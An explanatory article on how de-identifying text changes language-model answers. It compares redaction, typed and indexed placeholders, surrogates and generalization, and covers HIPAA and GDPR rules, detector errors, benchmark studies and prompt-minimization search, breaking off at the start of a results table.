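# How redacting or pseudonymizing text changes what a language model concludes

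## What redaction and pseudonymization do to a text

De-identification means removing or replacing the details in a text that identify a person. Hospitals have long done this before sharing patient notes for research. Hospitals, law firms, employers and chatbot users now also do it before sending text to a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, because the text often goes to another company's computers.

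De-identifying text by hand is slow: *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record* (Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues, 2010) cites an average of 87 seconds per clinical note. The paper reviews 18 automatic programs, most of which used hand-written patterns and lists of names. At the time, notes were de-identified mainly to build collections for research. But a language model often has to answer a question about the one person in the text, so a missing name, date or place can change the answer.

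In the usual process, a detector, often a small separate program, marks the spans of characters that identify someone. A rule then replaces each marked span, and the language model receives the altered text and answers. If the user needs real names in the answer, a program restores them from a saved table of replacements and originals. Restoration requires distinct replacements, because if every person in the text has become the same marker, the table cannot show which name belongs where.

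### One sentence in seven forms

Most of what follows depends on the replacement rule. Take an invented sentence from a transplant ward:

> On 3 March 2024 Anna Kowalski of Leeds gave a kidney to Peter Marsh; on 9 March Kowalski had a fever.

If a doctor asks a model what to check first, the answer depends on who has the fever. Kowalski, the donor, had an operation six days ago, so an infected wound is an obvious possibility. Marsh, the recipient, would be taking drugs that suppress the immune system, and the doctor would also have to consider rejection of the new organ.

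A replacement can preserve the kind of detail, such as a person or a date, and show which mentions refer to the same person. It can also keep the text reading like ordinary writing and preserve the original value itself.

| Form | The sentence afterwards | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | On [REDACTED] [REDACTED] of [REDACTED] gave a kidney to [REDACTED]; on [REDACTED] [REDACTED] had a fever. | Only the sign that something stood there |
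| Typed placeholders | On [DATE] [PERSON] of [PLACE] gave a kidney to [PERSON]; on [DATE] [PERSON] had a fever. | Kind |
| Indexed placeholders | On [DATE-1] [PERSON-1] of [PLACE-1] gave a kidney to [PERSON-2]; on [DATE-2] [PERSON-1] had a fever. | Kind and distinctness |
| Surrogates | On 21 April 2024 Julia Nowak of Hull gave a kidney to Martin Shaw; on 27 April Nowak had a fever. | Kind, distinctness and realism; the values are false |
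| Generalization | In 2024 a woman from a city in the UK gave a kidney to a man; some days later the woman had a fever. | Kind, realism and a coarser true value; distinctness only by luck |
| Partial masking | On x March 2024 Axxx Kxxxxxxx of Lxxxx gave a kidney to Pxxxx Mxxxx; on x March Kxxxxxxx had a fever. | Part of the value, and with it most of the kind and distinctness |
| Random strings | On q7Zf2 Lx09bT of m4RkW gave a kidney to 8vHcPd; on tT31u Lx09bT had a fever. | Distinctness, if the same person always gets the same string |

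Grammar often reveals what kind of detail was redacted: whoever "gave a kidney" is a person. But redaction removes the link between the donor and the fever, and typed placeholders do not restore it. Indexed placeholders do, but only if the program recognizes that "Anna Kowalski" and "Kowalski" are the same woman. Otherwise, the text will seem to describe three people instead of two.

Surrogates read most naturally. In the table, both dates have moved by 49 days, so the six-day gap between operation and fever is still correct. None of the placeholders in the table preserve that gap. But the text with surrogates now contains unmarked falsehoods. A model asked for the nearest transplant center will name the one nearest Hull, whereas a placeholder would show that the city is missing. Surrogates also carry their own hints. "Nowak" happens to preserve a Polish surname and "Julia" a woman's first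 name, and a different draw would have changed both.

Generalization is the only form in the table that replaces details with other true statements. Readers can still distinguish the two patients here because one is a woman and the other a man. If both were women, the sentence would be as ambiguous as the redacted version. Partial masking keeps the most of the original text but gives the weakest protection, since anyone with a list of the ward's patients could fill in the missing letters.

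Pseudonymization means replacing identifiers consistently and separately storing the key, the table that reverses the replacement. The replacements can be indexed placeholders, surrogates or random strings.

### Which details identify a person

A direct identifier, such as a full name or a patient number, is enough to identify someone by itself, while a quasi-identifier does so only in combination with others. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, only one person may be doing both. In the transplant sentence, the city, the date and the donation are quasi-identifiers. A neighbor who knew that Kowalski was in hospital that week could identify her from them without seeing her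 name.

US health law mostly handles this with a list. Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy statute, a hospital or insurer can treat a text as de-identified if it follows the Safe Harbor method, which stands in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (the eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations). The hospital must remove 18 types of identifier:

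- names;
- places smaller than a state, although the first three digits of a zip code may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people;
- all parts of dates except the year, and exact ages over 89;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and e-mail addresses;
- social security, medical record, health plan and account numbers;
- certificate and license numbers, vehicle identifiers and device identifiers;
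- web addresses and IP addresses;
- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers;
- full-face photographs;
- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The list applies to the patient and to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. In the example, Safe Harbor removes both names, Leeds, and the days and months, but leaves 2024, the kidney and the fever. Occupation, ethnic origin and diagnosis are not on the list, so quasi-identifiers other than places, dates and ages mostly stay unless the catch-all item or the knowledge condition requires their removal.

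Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine and document that the risk of identification is very small. The US health department's page *Workshop on the HIPAA Privacy Rule's De-Identification Standard* explains that HIPAA does not restrict the use of text that passes either way. A hospital may attach a code that lets it identify the patient again, provided that it does not derive the code from information about the patient, such as initials, and does not disclose how the code works.

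### Pseudonymized and anonymous data in EU law

Under European law, which has no such list, the test is whether anyone can still work out who the person is. If nobody can, the data are anonymous and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply. The regulation defines pseudonymized data as data that nobody can attribute to a specific person without additional information, which the holder must keep separately and protect. Korff notes in a handbook extract that this additional information is usually called the key. Under an explanatory clause, available as DSGVO-Portal's *GDPR Recital 26*, data that someone could attribute to a person with such a key count as information about an identifiable person.

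In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether pseudonymized data are personal data for a recipient who has no key. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and passed some of them, pseudonymized, to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that pseudonymized data are not personal data in every case and for every holder, because pseudonymization may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. It also held that the Board's duty to tell commenters about the recipients of their data applied whether or not Deloitte could identify the commenters, because the duty arose when the Board collected the comments, and the Board could identify who wrote them.

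The same file can be personal data for one recipient and anonymous for another, so the recipient's role matters a lot when text is sent to a language model. The EDPB contrasts an agency that analyzes customer records on a retailer's behalf with an independent institute that receives patient excerpts for its own research. The records are personal data for the agency because the retailer can identify the customers. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on its own means of identifying the patients. By that reasoning, a company that runs a model on a hospital's instructions is like the agency, and the GDPR still applies to the hospital's prompts after the names are replaced. Under the draft guidelines, a contractual promise not to identify anyone can only complement technical measures.

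The EU is negotiating the GDPR's definition of personal data. The European Commission has proposed to write into the regulation that information is not personal data for a holder who has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states decided in October 2026 to defend the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymization.

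### The detector and its two errors

A detail can be replaced only if the detector finds it. OpenAI (2026) released one such detector, Privacy Filter, in April, with a model card describing its design and tests. It is small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser, so the unfiltered text can stay on the user's machine. It labels eight kinds of detail: private persons, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the program estimates how likely it is to begin, continue, end or wholly make up a span with each label, or to be ordinary text. It then picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, which helps stop it from cutting an address in half.

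By default, the tool replaces private details with typed placeholders, and a setting makes it use one marker for all of them. In the sample e-mail in OpenAI's announcement, the sender and the recipient both become [PRIVATE_PERSON]. A product's launch date becomes [PRIVATE_DATE], although it identifies nobody and the label is meant for dates that identify a private person. A model given the redacted e-mail could not provide the launch date.

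That is over-redaction, one of the two errors a detector can make. The other is to miss a real identifier. Recall measures misses and precision measures over-redaction:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{identifiers found}}{\text{all true identifiers}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{identifiers found}}{\text{everything marked}}$$

On a large synthetic benchmark, Privacy Filter reached 98.0% recall and 94.0% precision, but its performance depends heavily on the text. In OpenAI's tests, recall for phone numbers was 92% when a phrase introduced the number and 32% when the number appeared alone. On a set of medical and legal questions, the filter found 80% of the identifiers, and only 41% of what it marked was correct according to the labels. Precision was low partly because the labels covered only the person asking, while the filter also marked other people. Training the filter on a tenth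 of the set's training data raised both recall and precision to 96%. OpenAI warns against treating the tool as a guarantee of anonymity.

A detector can find nearly all the identifying words in a text and still remove many harmless ones. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine detectors on 3,650 records from a group of UK hospitals, in which clinicians had marked 17,496 identifying words. The best detector, a Microsoft service, had 95.0% recall and 92.8% precision. Over the whole set, those rates would leave about 870 identifying words in place and remove about 1,300 harmless ones. Llama-3-8B, a small general-purpose language model used as a detector, would rank above the Microsoft service on recall alone, at 99.0%, but its precision was only 7.7%. It removed about twelve harmless words for every identifying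 one, including some diagnoses and symptoms.

An identifier that the detector misses harms the person in the text but usually doesn't change the model's answer. Over-redaction can ruin the answer without protecting anyone. In orthopedic notes, for example, a detector could easily mistake the "Colles" in "Colles fracture", a broken wrist named after a surgeon, for a name that needs removing. So when accuracy falls after de-identification, the cause may be that the detector removed the diagnosis, not the form of replacement.

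### Measuring the cost, and what a gain means

The drop in score from de-identification is the model's score on the original text minus its score on the de-identified text, with the same questions and marking. If a model answers 82% of questions correctly from the originals and 79% from the redacted versions, the drop is three percentage points. Individual answers can change even when the drop is near zero. If five answers in a hundred go from right to wrong and five others go from wrong to right, the score stays the same even though ten answers changed.

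Scores sometimes rise after redaction. In *Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?*, Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller (2022) used an older design, training models on altered clinical text and testing them on the originals. When they replaced every identifier the detector found with "XXXX", scores rose on three of six datasets and fell on the other three, never by more than 1.6%. Only one change, a gain, was statistically significant. With six tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. The researchers suggest two possible explanations, chance and the removal of mostly irrelevant information.

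Can losing information really help? For an ideal reasoner it cannot. Let $X$ be the original text and $g(X)$ the de-identified version. Whoever holds $X$ can run the de-identifying program on it and then answer exactly as someone holding only $g(X)$ would. Every strategy $d$ that works on the redacted text is therefore also open to the holder of the original, and the best average score from the original is at least as high:

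$$\max_d \; \mathbb{E}[\text{score}(d(X))] \;\ge\; \max_d \; \mathbb{E}[\text{score}(d(g(X)))]$$

This holds on average, but in a single case a true detail can mislead anyone. It also does not imply that redaction must hurt, because an ideal reasoner gives an irrelevant name no weight and loses nothing when it is removed.

If redaction improves a model's accuracy by more than chance would explain, the gain points to a flaw. Often the likely source is the model, because a surname may have affected how it interpreted a symptom. But the original data may also be wrong, for instance if a clerk filed a note under the wrong patient's name, or the scoring may be flawed because whoever wrote the answer key worked from the redacted version.

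Faulty scoring can also make redaction look worse than it is. If the answer key consists of past human decisions that depended partly on race, a model will match those decisions better when the text reveals race. Redaction will then seem to lower the model's accuracy, even if its judgments have become fairer.

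## How losing track of who is who affects reasoning

Some questions have an answer only if the reader can tell the people in them apart. Tests of language models often include puzzles like this one:

> Ines has the key, Omar the lamp, Ruth the map, Tariq the bell and Wen the cup. Ines and Ruth swap objects. Then Omar and Wen swap, and finally Ruth and Tariq. What does Tariq have now?

Tariq has the key, which went from Ines to Ruth in the first swap and from Ruth to Tariq in the last. With typed placeholders, the puzzle becomes:

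> [PERSON] has the key, [PERSON] the lamp, [PERSON] the map, [PERSON] the bell and [PERSON] the cup. [PERSON] and [PERSON] swap objects. Then [PERSON] and [PERSON] swap, and finally [PERSON] and [PERSON]. What does [PERSON] have now?

No reader can do better on this version than guess, which gives the right answer one time in five. Any of ten pairs could have made each of the three swaps, so there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible sequences. After each sequence the five people hold five different objects, and the question could be about any of the five people. That makes 5,000 possible readings, and each object is the right answer in exactly 1,000 of them.

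Indexed placeholders keep the puzzle solvable. PERSON-1 starts with the key and swaps with PERSON-3, who later swaps with PERSON-4, so PERSON-4 has the key. A program can then replace PERSON-4 with "Tariq" in the answer. Surrogates and random strings work equally well, as long as each of the five people keeps a distinct label throughout.

### When everyone gets the same marker

Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, measured how typed placeholders affect answers to questions like this. They used spaCy, a widely used detector, to replace names, places, organizations, dates, times and several other kinds of detail in standard benchmarks (sets of questions with an answer key). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B then answered both the original and redacted versions. The few solved examples at the top of each prompt were left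 unredacted.

The table gives some of Claude's scores, in percent. For the tasks where scores fell most, Pal and colleagues also tried removing fewer kinds of detail.

| Task | Original | All kinds removed | Fewer kinds removed | Kinds still removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review favorable? (IMDB) | 95.8 | 95.5 | | |
| Find an answer in a passage (SQuAD 2.0) | 65.8 | 57.8 | | |
| Count and calculate from a passage (DROP) | 92.1 | 54.2 | 79.3 | Names, places, organizations |
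| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 96.9 | 44.6 | 90.1 | Names, places, organizations |
| Work out a date | 92.8 | 40.6 | 86.3 | Names |
| Answer questions about a table of penguins | 99.3 | 30.8 | 82.9 | Names, organizations |
| Track five swapped objects | 100.0 | 8.8 | 95.0 | Places, organizations, dates |
| Track seven swapped objects | 100.0 | 4.8 | 93.0 | Places, organizations, dates |

Claude lost more than a quarter of its score on six of the 17 tasks and almost nothing on film reviews, where the adjectives express the opinion. Pal and colleagues also trained two small, older models, BART and GPT-2, on the original texts of several benchmarks and tested them on redacted texts. On entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, BART fell from about 86% to about 82%.

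Identity matters more when the task is to compare two texts. BART's accuracy at spotting duplicate questions on the website Quora fell from 90.4% to 83.8% after redaction. This may be because redaction can make different questions identical. For example, "Is Lagos bigger than Accra?" and "Is Rome bigger than Paris?" become the same question when typed placeholders replace the city names. Training BART on redacted questions raised its accuracy to 88.5%.

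Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026), in *Redakto*, extended this work to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They trained three older classifiers on the original texts to predict whether the court found any violation. The documents contained 86 marked details on average, yet the classifiers scored between 0.82 and 0.86 on the altered texts, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 on the originals. The type of replacement, whether a typed placeholder, a random string or the same "XXXX" everywhere, made no consistent difference. Classifying a long document by its overall content apparently doesn't require tracking which applicant did what.

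The swapping puzzles are the opposite case. Each five-object question offers five options, so blind guessing would score about 20%. Claude scored 8.8% and GPT-4o scored 4.0%, probably because they often refused to guess. In an example from Pal and colleagues, both models point out that information is missing and give no answer. That is the right response to a question with no determinate answer, but it gets no credit under the answer key.

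Pal and colleagues left the three-object version out of their main comparison because it was one of several tasks that even a human could not do without the names. The same is true of the five- and seven-object versions. So the fall from 100% to 8.8% is good evidence that typed placeholders can make a question unanswerable, but it is weak evidence of how well Claude reasons over redacted text. When the researchers kept the names and removed only places, organizations and dates, Claude scored 95%.

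With names, places and organizations removed, Claude still solved 90.1% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems, about seven points fewer than with the originals. Accuracy fell another 45 points when the detector also removed details such as dates and times, which an arithmetic problem may need and which identify nobody in a made-up exercise. Replacing names with a shared marker does less harm in school problems than in a puzzle about swaps, because school problems often have only one person in them, or people whose roles are obvious.

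Mistral 7B, the weakest of the three models, handled missing names differently. In the printed example, it numbered the identical markers as if they stood for different people, reasoned about these invented people and reached the correct answer. Pal and colleagues think this habit explains why redaction hurt Mistral less, and why its scores even rose on three tasks. But the rises were only 0.1 points on film reviews and 1.6 points (about four questions in 250) on each of two reasoning tasks. Mistral's score on the five-object puzzles also had little room to fall. It was 27.6% on the originals and 18.0% on the redacted versions, neither far from chance.

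In practice, guessing who is who is worse than refusing to answer. If the transplant sentence had typed placeholders instead of names, a model that guesses as Mistral does would assign the fever to either the donor or the recipient and advise the doctor on that basis. Its answer would look as confident as one based on the real names.

### Eleven benchmarks with indexed placeholders

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, tested a form of replacement that should avoid this problem. Their tool turned every "London" in a text into LOC-1 and every "Berlin" into LOC-2. It detects identifiers with a small language model, which finds over 91% of them. A program restored the original values in each answer before the answer was scored.

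The study tested five models on 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks. The models were GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-27B and Teuken-7B, a European model. The averages below are based on these models' scores, and changes are given in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Marked details per question | Average change over five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | Answering from retrieved documents | 79.5 | −34.6 |
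| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 7.4 | −6.4 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 2.5 | −4.4 |
| IFEval | Following detailed instructions | 0.7 | −3.8 |
| WMT 2014 | Translation from English to German | 4.2 | −2.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning puzzles | 52.4 | −2.6 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 1.0 | −1.8 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 17.3 | −1.4 |
| ARC | School science | 0.8 | −1.2 |
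| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps over long stories | 67.5 | −0.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite popular misconceptions | 12.7 | +3.8 |

The RGB benchmark accounts for 62% of the total loss, and GPT-4o mini's score on it fell from 0.80 to 0.32. On the other benchmarks, a change of a few points in a single score could be noise, because a score of 0.70 on 500 questions has a margin of error of about four points. But 38 of the 50 scores on those benchmarks fell and only seven rose, so a small average loss is probably real.

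The number of replacements doesn't explain the pattern. Deußer and colleagues found no significant correlation between the loss and the number of marked details, the number of distinct ones or the length of the text. MuSR is the benchmark most like the swapping puzzle, since its stories make 67 references to about nine different people, places and things, but scores on it fell by less than a point.

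Scores collapsed on RGB, where each question comes with several documents, some of them irrelevant, and the model has to find the answer among them. Deußer and colleagues suggest that placeholders disrupt how models combine the documents. The scores may also have fallen for a more mechanical reason. RGB texts contain about 35 distinct details each, four times as many as MuSR stories, and documents by different writers often refer to the same thing in different ways. If one document has "2 January" and another "Jan. 2", a tool that treats them as two different dates breaks the link between the documents. The tool may also restore the answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognize. The paper prints five questions in both versions, but none is from RGB, so it is hard to say how much of the largest loss comes from the models' reasoning.

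### Do stronger models suffer more?

Deußer and colleagues conclude that more capable models rely more on specific names and are therefore less robust to losing them, but their scores support only part of this conclusion. In other experiments, stronger models were more tolerant of removed text.

| Model | Average score, original | Loss in points | Share of score lost | Loss without RGB, in points | RGB before and after |
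|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.9 | 6.9 | 10% | 3.2 | 0.82 → 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.5 | 6.8 | 11% | 2.7 | 0.80 → 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 | 5.2 | 9% | 2.2 | 0.69 → 0.34 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 50.0 | 4.3 | 9% | 2.3 | 0.63 → 0.39 |
| Teuken-7B | 28.3 | 2.3 | 8% | 0.3 | 0.53 → 0.31 |

The stronger models lose more points, but all five lose a similar share of their score, between 8% and 11%. This is what one would expect if placeholders spoil roughly the same fraction of the questions each model could otherwise answer. On RGB, by contrast, the models started between 0.53 and 0.82 and all ended between 0.31 and 0.39. Whatever made RGB so hard with placeholders brought every model down to about the same level, so the best models lost the most.

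Teuken's losses are also small partly because some of its scores could hardly fall. It scored 0.00 on ARC and 0.01 on HellaSwag before any replacement. Gemma scored 0.00 on HellaSwag. These questions normally offer four options, so random guessing would score about 0.25. A zero almost certainly means the model's answers did not match the format the scoring program required.

Deußer and colleagues emphasize TruthfulQA as the exception, the one benchmark on which all five models held steady or improved. In their table, however, four models rose by between 1 and 8 points, while GPT-4o mini slipped from 0.61 to 0.60. They suggest that a familiar name can trigger a false belief that the model memorized in training, so hiding the name removes the trigger. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately. In the only TruthfulQA question they print, hiding a name made the answer worse. Asked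 which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science, the model correctly named the United Kingdom. When a placeholder replaced "Europe", it answered with a made-up marker for a country name and scored zero.

### Five forms of replacement, and a notice

Deußer and colleagues also compared forms of replacement for GPT-4o mini on MedQA, MuSR and RGB. They call typed placeholders "generalization" and indexed placeholders "pseudonymization", which differs from the usage here.

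The effect is clearest on MuSR, where GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 or 0.73 on the original stories (the paper gives both figures) and 0.70 with indexed placeholders. Typed placeholders lowered the score to 0.58 and redaction lowered it to 0.52. So in stories with many recurring characters, keeping the characters distinct saved at least 12 points. Random strings and partial masking scored about the same as indexed placeholders or slightly lower, except on RGB, where partial masking scored much lower.

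This is the best direct evidence that distinctness matters, but part of the gap may come from scoring. A program can't restore names from identical markers, so a model could identify the correct person in a story and still lose the point because its answer contains only "[REDACTED]". Deußer and colleagues mention both this problem and the loss of distinctness, but their scores don't separate the two.

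They also tried telling GPT-4o mini that its input was anonymized. One notice was a single line, and a longer one explained that sensitive details had been removed and asked for the best possible answer anyway. Neither made a consistent difference on any of the three benchmarks. This isn't very surprising, since the placeholders already make the removal obvious and a notice doesn't restore the missing details. Neither notice explained the numbering, for instance that LOC-1 always means the same place, and explaining it might help more.

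### What the wrong answers have in common

The questions that Deußer and colleagues print include cases of lost information, over-redaction and faulty scoring.

An MMLU-Pro question gives the price of a euro as $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today, and asks what happened to the currencies. The tool replaced both prices with numbered placeholders, which keep the prices distinct but don't show which is higher. A careful model would have answered that this information was missing. The model in this case assumed that a euro now cost more dollars, which happened to be true, but then made a reasoning error and concluded that the euro had lost value. Replacing the prices also had no privacy benefit, because an exchange rate doesn't identify anyone.

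The eclipse question, from ARC, is a purer case of over-redaction. It asks when a solar eclipse occurs, and the correct answer is when the Moon blocks the Earth from the Sun. The tool replaced the Earth and the Sun with location placeholders but left the Moon alone. The model then switched from the correct option to one in which the shadow of LOC-1 falls on LOC-2. The correct option could still be identified, because it was the only one in which the Moon blocked anything, and it implied that neither LOC-1 nor LOC-2 was the Moon. But the placeholders made an easy question harder by requiring this inference, and the model got it wrong. Deußer and colleagues instead take the example to show that hiding key names can make the right answer impossible to identify.

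In the MedQA example, a man has infertility, a history of repeated upper respiratory infections in childhood, and a heart on the wrong side of his body. The question asks which class of protein is faulty, and the answer key has C, a type of motor protein. Given the original text, the model chose D. The tool then wrongly labeled three of the four options as products and replaced them with markers, leaving only option A readable. It also replaced "his wife" with the invented name "Azalea Kahler", although the method was supposed to use placeholders. The model then chose A, with a comment that it could not really decide, and received full marks even though the key has C.

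Deußer and colleagues call this improvement a coincidence, but A is wrong according to the answer key that they print beside it, so they counted a wrong answer to a question the detector had ruined as a gain for anonymization.

A BIG-Bench Hard question about a Mars rover shows another scoring problem. The model chose the correct option, D, with both the original and the altered text, but it scored zero when it wrote the letter and the full option for the original, and one when it wrote only the letter for the altered version. If this was common, it would help explain why none of the five models scored above 0.25 on BIG-Bench Hard, while GPT-4o scored at least 65% on every original BIG-Bench Hard task that Pal and colleagues report. Small score changes on a benchmark graded this way may reflect how the models format their answers.

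The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they can't show how often each kind of error occurred. But three of the four involve details that a better detector would have left in place. Hiding only real identifiers would therefore probably lower scores by less than the few points reported in the tables.

### Newer models

Although Deußer and colleagues published in September 2026, the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. The models' age doesn't matter for the puzzle with identical markers, because no model can recover information that the text no longer contains. A newer model can at most recognize more reliably that information is missing. When placeholders keep people distinct, better models could improve the results noticeably.

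In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) examined how language models represent several people at once. The model they looked inside stores information about the current person in one part of its internal state and copies it to a separate part when the next person comes up. This lets it answer questions such as who came after Alice in a story. Open-weight models did little better than chance on sentences that tie two people to a single word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food." Recent frontier models understood these sentences, so they should also be better at keeping PERSON-1 and PERSON-2 apart, though the experiment didn't test this.

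*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. Two newer open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, had to write programs that find a time for a meeting or plan a day of meetings in different parts of a city. One version of each problem replaced all the people, days, times and places with numbered placeholders such as Person1, Day1 and T1. The researchers shuffled the numbers so that, for example, T1 was not necessarily earlier than T2. The program received the real values only when it ran.

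Accuracy rose by 2.6 points with placeholders over 800 paired comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +5.9. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS on one set of meeting problems, from 0.66 to 0.82, partly because of a flaw in how the model handled the originals. When given the real times, it sometimes worked out a schedule in its reasoning, made a mistake and copied the result into the program. With placeholders it had no schedule to copy, so the program had to do the search. But Qwen's reasoning grew 54% longer, in some cases because it considered unusual values that the placeholders might be hiding.

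The euro question would be easy in this set-up, because a model can write a program that compares two prices without knowing them. This works only if the problem's structure can be separated from its values, and if a trusted computer holds the values and runs the program. Amonkar and colleagues used placeholders on only two of their four sets of problems because the other two didn't have a structure that could be separated in this way.

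*PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) similarly splits the work between a large model in the cloud, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one on the user's device. The placeholders describe the role of each value. If a user asks what will be left in the bank after paying the rent, the cloud model receives only BALANCE and RENT and plans a subtraction, which the device carries out with the real numbers. On 100 GSM8K problems with the numbers hidden, the system got 99.3% right. On stories about families, in which the model has to work out how two people are related, it got 70.3% right while hiding every name. Gemini 3 Flash with a conventional detector got 67.7%, and that detector left 39% of the names visible. Both scores come from masked stories, so they don't show how masking itself affects accuracy, but they suggest that hiding more names need not reduce it.

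The system did much worse on longer tasks. Yuan and colleagues tested it as a customer service agent that looks up records and changes bookings or orders. Hiding names, e-mail addresses, dates, products and other details cut its completion rate from 84.7% to 64.0% on airline tasks and from 89.8% to 58.5% on retail tasks. One likely reason is that an agent constantly has to apply rules to values, such as checking whether a booking is recent enough to cancel. Each check needs a separate tool call if the agent can't see the date. The small model on the device also has to label every value correctly at each step, which creates many chances for error.

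Open-ended requests usually have no answer key, so researchers let another model judge the answers. In one such test in *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a small model, Qwen 3.5 4B, answered 50 prompts containing personal details, both as written and with placeholders. The judge preferred the answer to the original prompt 78% of the time. The paper calls this loss in quality modest, but the percentage doesn't measure how much better those answers were. A judge could prefer an answer every time because it was slightly more specific.

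In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested which personal details affect the quality of a model's answers. They removed one personal statement at a time from 384 prompts that each contained exactly five. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the prompts, and a second model scored the quality of the answers on a scale without natural units. When the user wanted a task carried out, removing statements about relationships and social ties lowered the score by 14.25 points, one of the largest drops they report. Removing health details from the same kind of request made almost no difference (+0.19).

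They also compared removal with surrogates, and the invented values sometimes did far more damage than deletion. When the user asked the model to carry out a task, replacing a health detail with a false one scored 14 points lower than deleting it, because the model treated the invented condition as fact and planned around it. In personal conversations, an invented health detail scored 1.6 points higher than none, since it gave the model something to respond to sympathetically. A surrogate name is harmless in the swapping puzzle because the answer doesn't depend on the name, but an invented illness in a request for a diet plan changes the right answer.

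## How much of a prompt can be removed before the answer suffers

The benchmark experiments mostly removed every detail of certain kinds and measured how far scores fell. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) instead held answer quality fixed and searched for the most private version of each prompt that still achieved it.

### The search

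Let $x$ be a user's message in which a detector has marked $n$ personal details. Each detail gets one of three actions: keep it, generalize it, or replace it with a placeholder. Zhou and colleagues call the last action redaction, but their markers have numbers, as in [NAME1] and [NAME2], so they are indexed placeholders. If $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ lists the chosen actions, the problem is

$$\max_{a} \; \text{Priv}\big(\tau(x;a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Util}\big(R(F(\tau(x;a));a)\big) \ge \gamma$$

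Here $\tau(x;a)$ is the altered message, $F$ is the model that answers it, and $R$ puts the original values back into the answer. Priv measures privacy, Util measures the quality of the answer, and $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable quality, regardless of any gain in privacy.

Each detail can be kept, generalized or replaced with a placeholder, so a message with seven details has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible versions. The search avoids trying them all by working in two stages. It first tests each detail separately, with everything else kept. If the answer fails with both the placeholder and the generalization, the search keeps that detail from then on. If it fails only with the placeholder, the detail starts out generalized.

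The second stage begins with the most private version that these tests allow. If the answer fails, the program creates new versions, each relaxing one detail by one step, either from a placeholder to a generalization or from a generalization to the original. It then tries the most private untested version, and stops at the first one that passes.

Take an invented prompt with three details:

> Plan two days in Porto for my father, who is 78 and has a bad knee.

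The search might go like this:

| Stage | City | Age | Health | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [PLACE-1] | 78 | a bad knee | Fails: the model asks which city |
| 1 | a city in Portugal | 78 | a bad knee | Fails: the model plans a trip to Lisbon |
| 1 | Porto | [AGE-1] | a bad knee | Passes: short walks |
| 1 | Porto | 78 | [HEALTH-1] | Passes: short walks |
| 2 | Porto | [AGE-1] | [HEALTH-1] | Fails: a full day on steep streets |
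| 2 | Porto | in his seventies | [HEALTH-1] | Passes: short walks |

Generalizing only the age or only the knee also passes in stage 1. The answer depends on the father being unable to walk far, and the model can infer this from either detail. It can't if both are generalized, which is why the second stage is necessary.

The program could also have tried "[AGE-1]" with "a joint problem". It decides which version is more private using a small model that Zhou and colleagues trained on 4,840 comparisons labeled by OpenAI's o3. That model agreed with human annotators on 71% of 150 test pairs, and on 89% of the pairs where at least four-fifths of the annotators agreed. The annotators reached that level of agreement on fewer than half of the pairs.

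This search provides a benchmark and training data for practical tools, but it can't protect a live prompt. To check the answer to an altered open-ended prompt, the program needs the answer to the original one, so the model has to be given every detail that the search is meant to hide.

### What nine models could do without

The open-ended prompts were 315 real chatbot messages from ShareGPT and WildChat, each with at least three personal details. GPT-4o compared each restored answer with the answer to the original message and passed or failed it. The multiple-choice questions were 108 medical ones from MedQA and 110 legal ones from CaseHOLD. A version of one of these questions passed only if the model chose the right option in all five tries.

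The table gives the percentage of details that the search replaced with placeholders and the percentage it kept. The search generalized the rest.

| Model | Placeholder, open-ended | Placeholder, multiple-choice | Kept, open-ended | Kept, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
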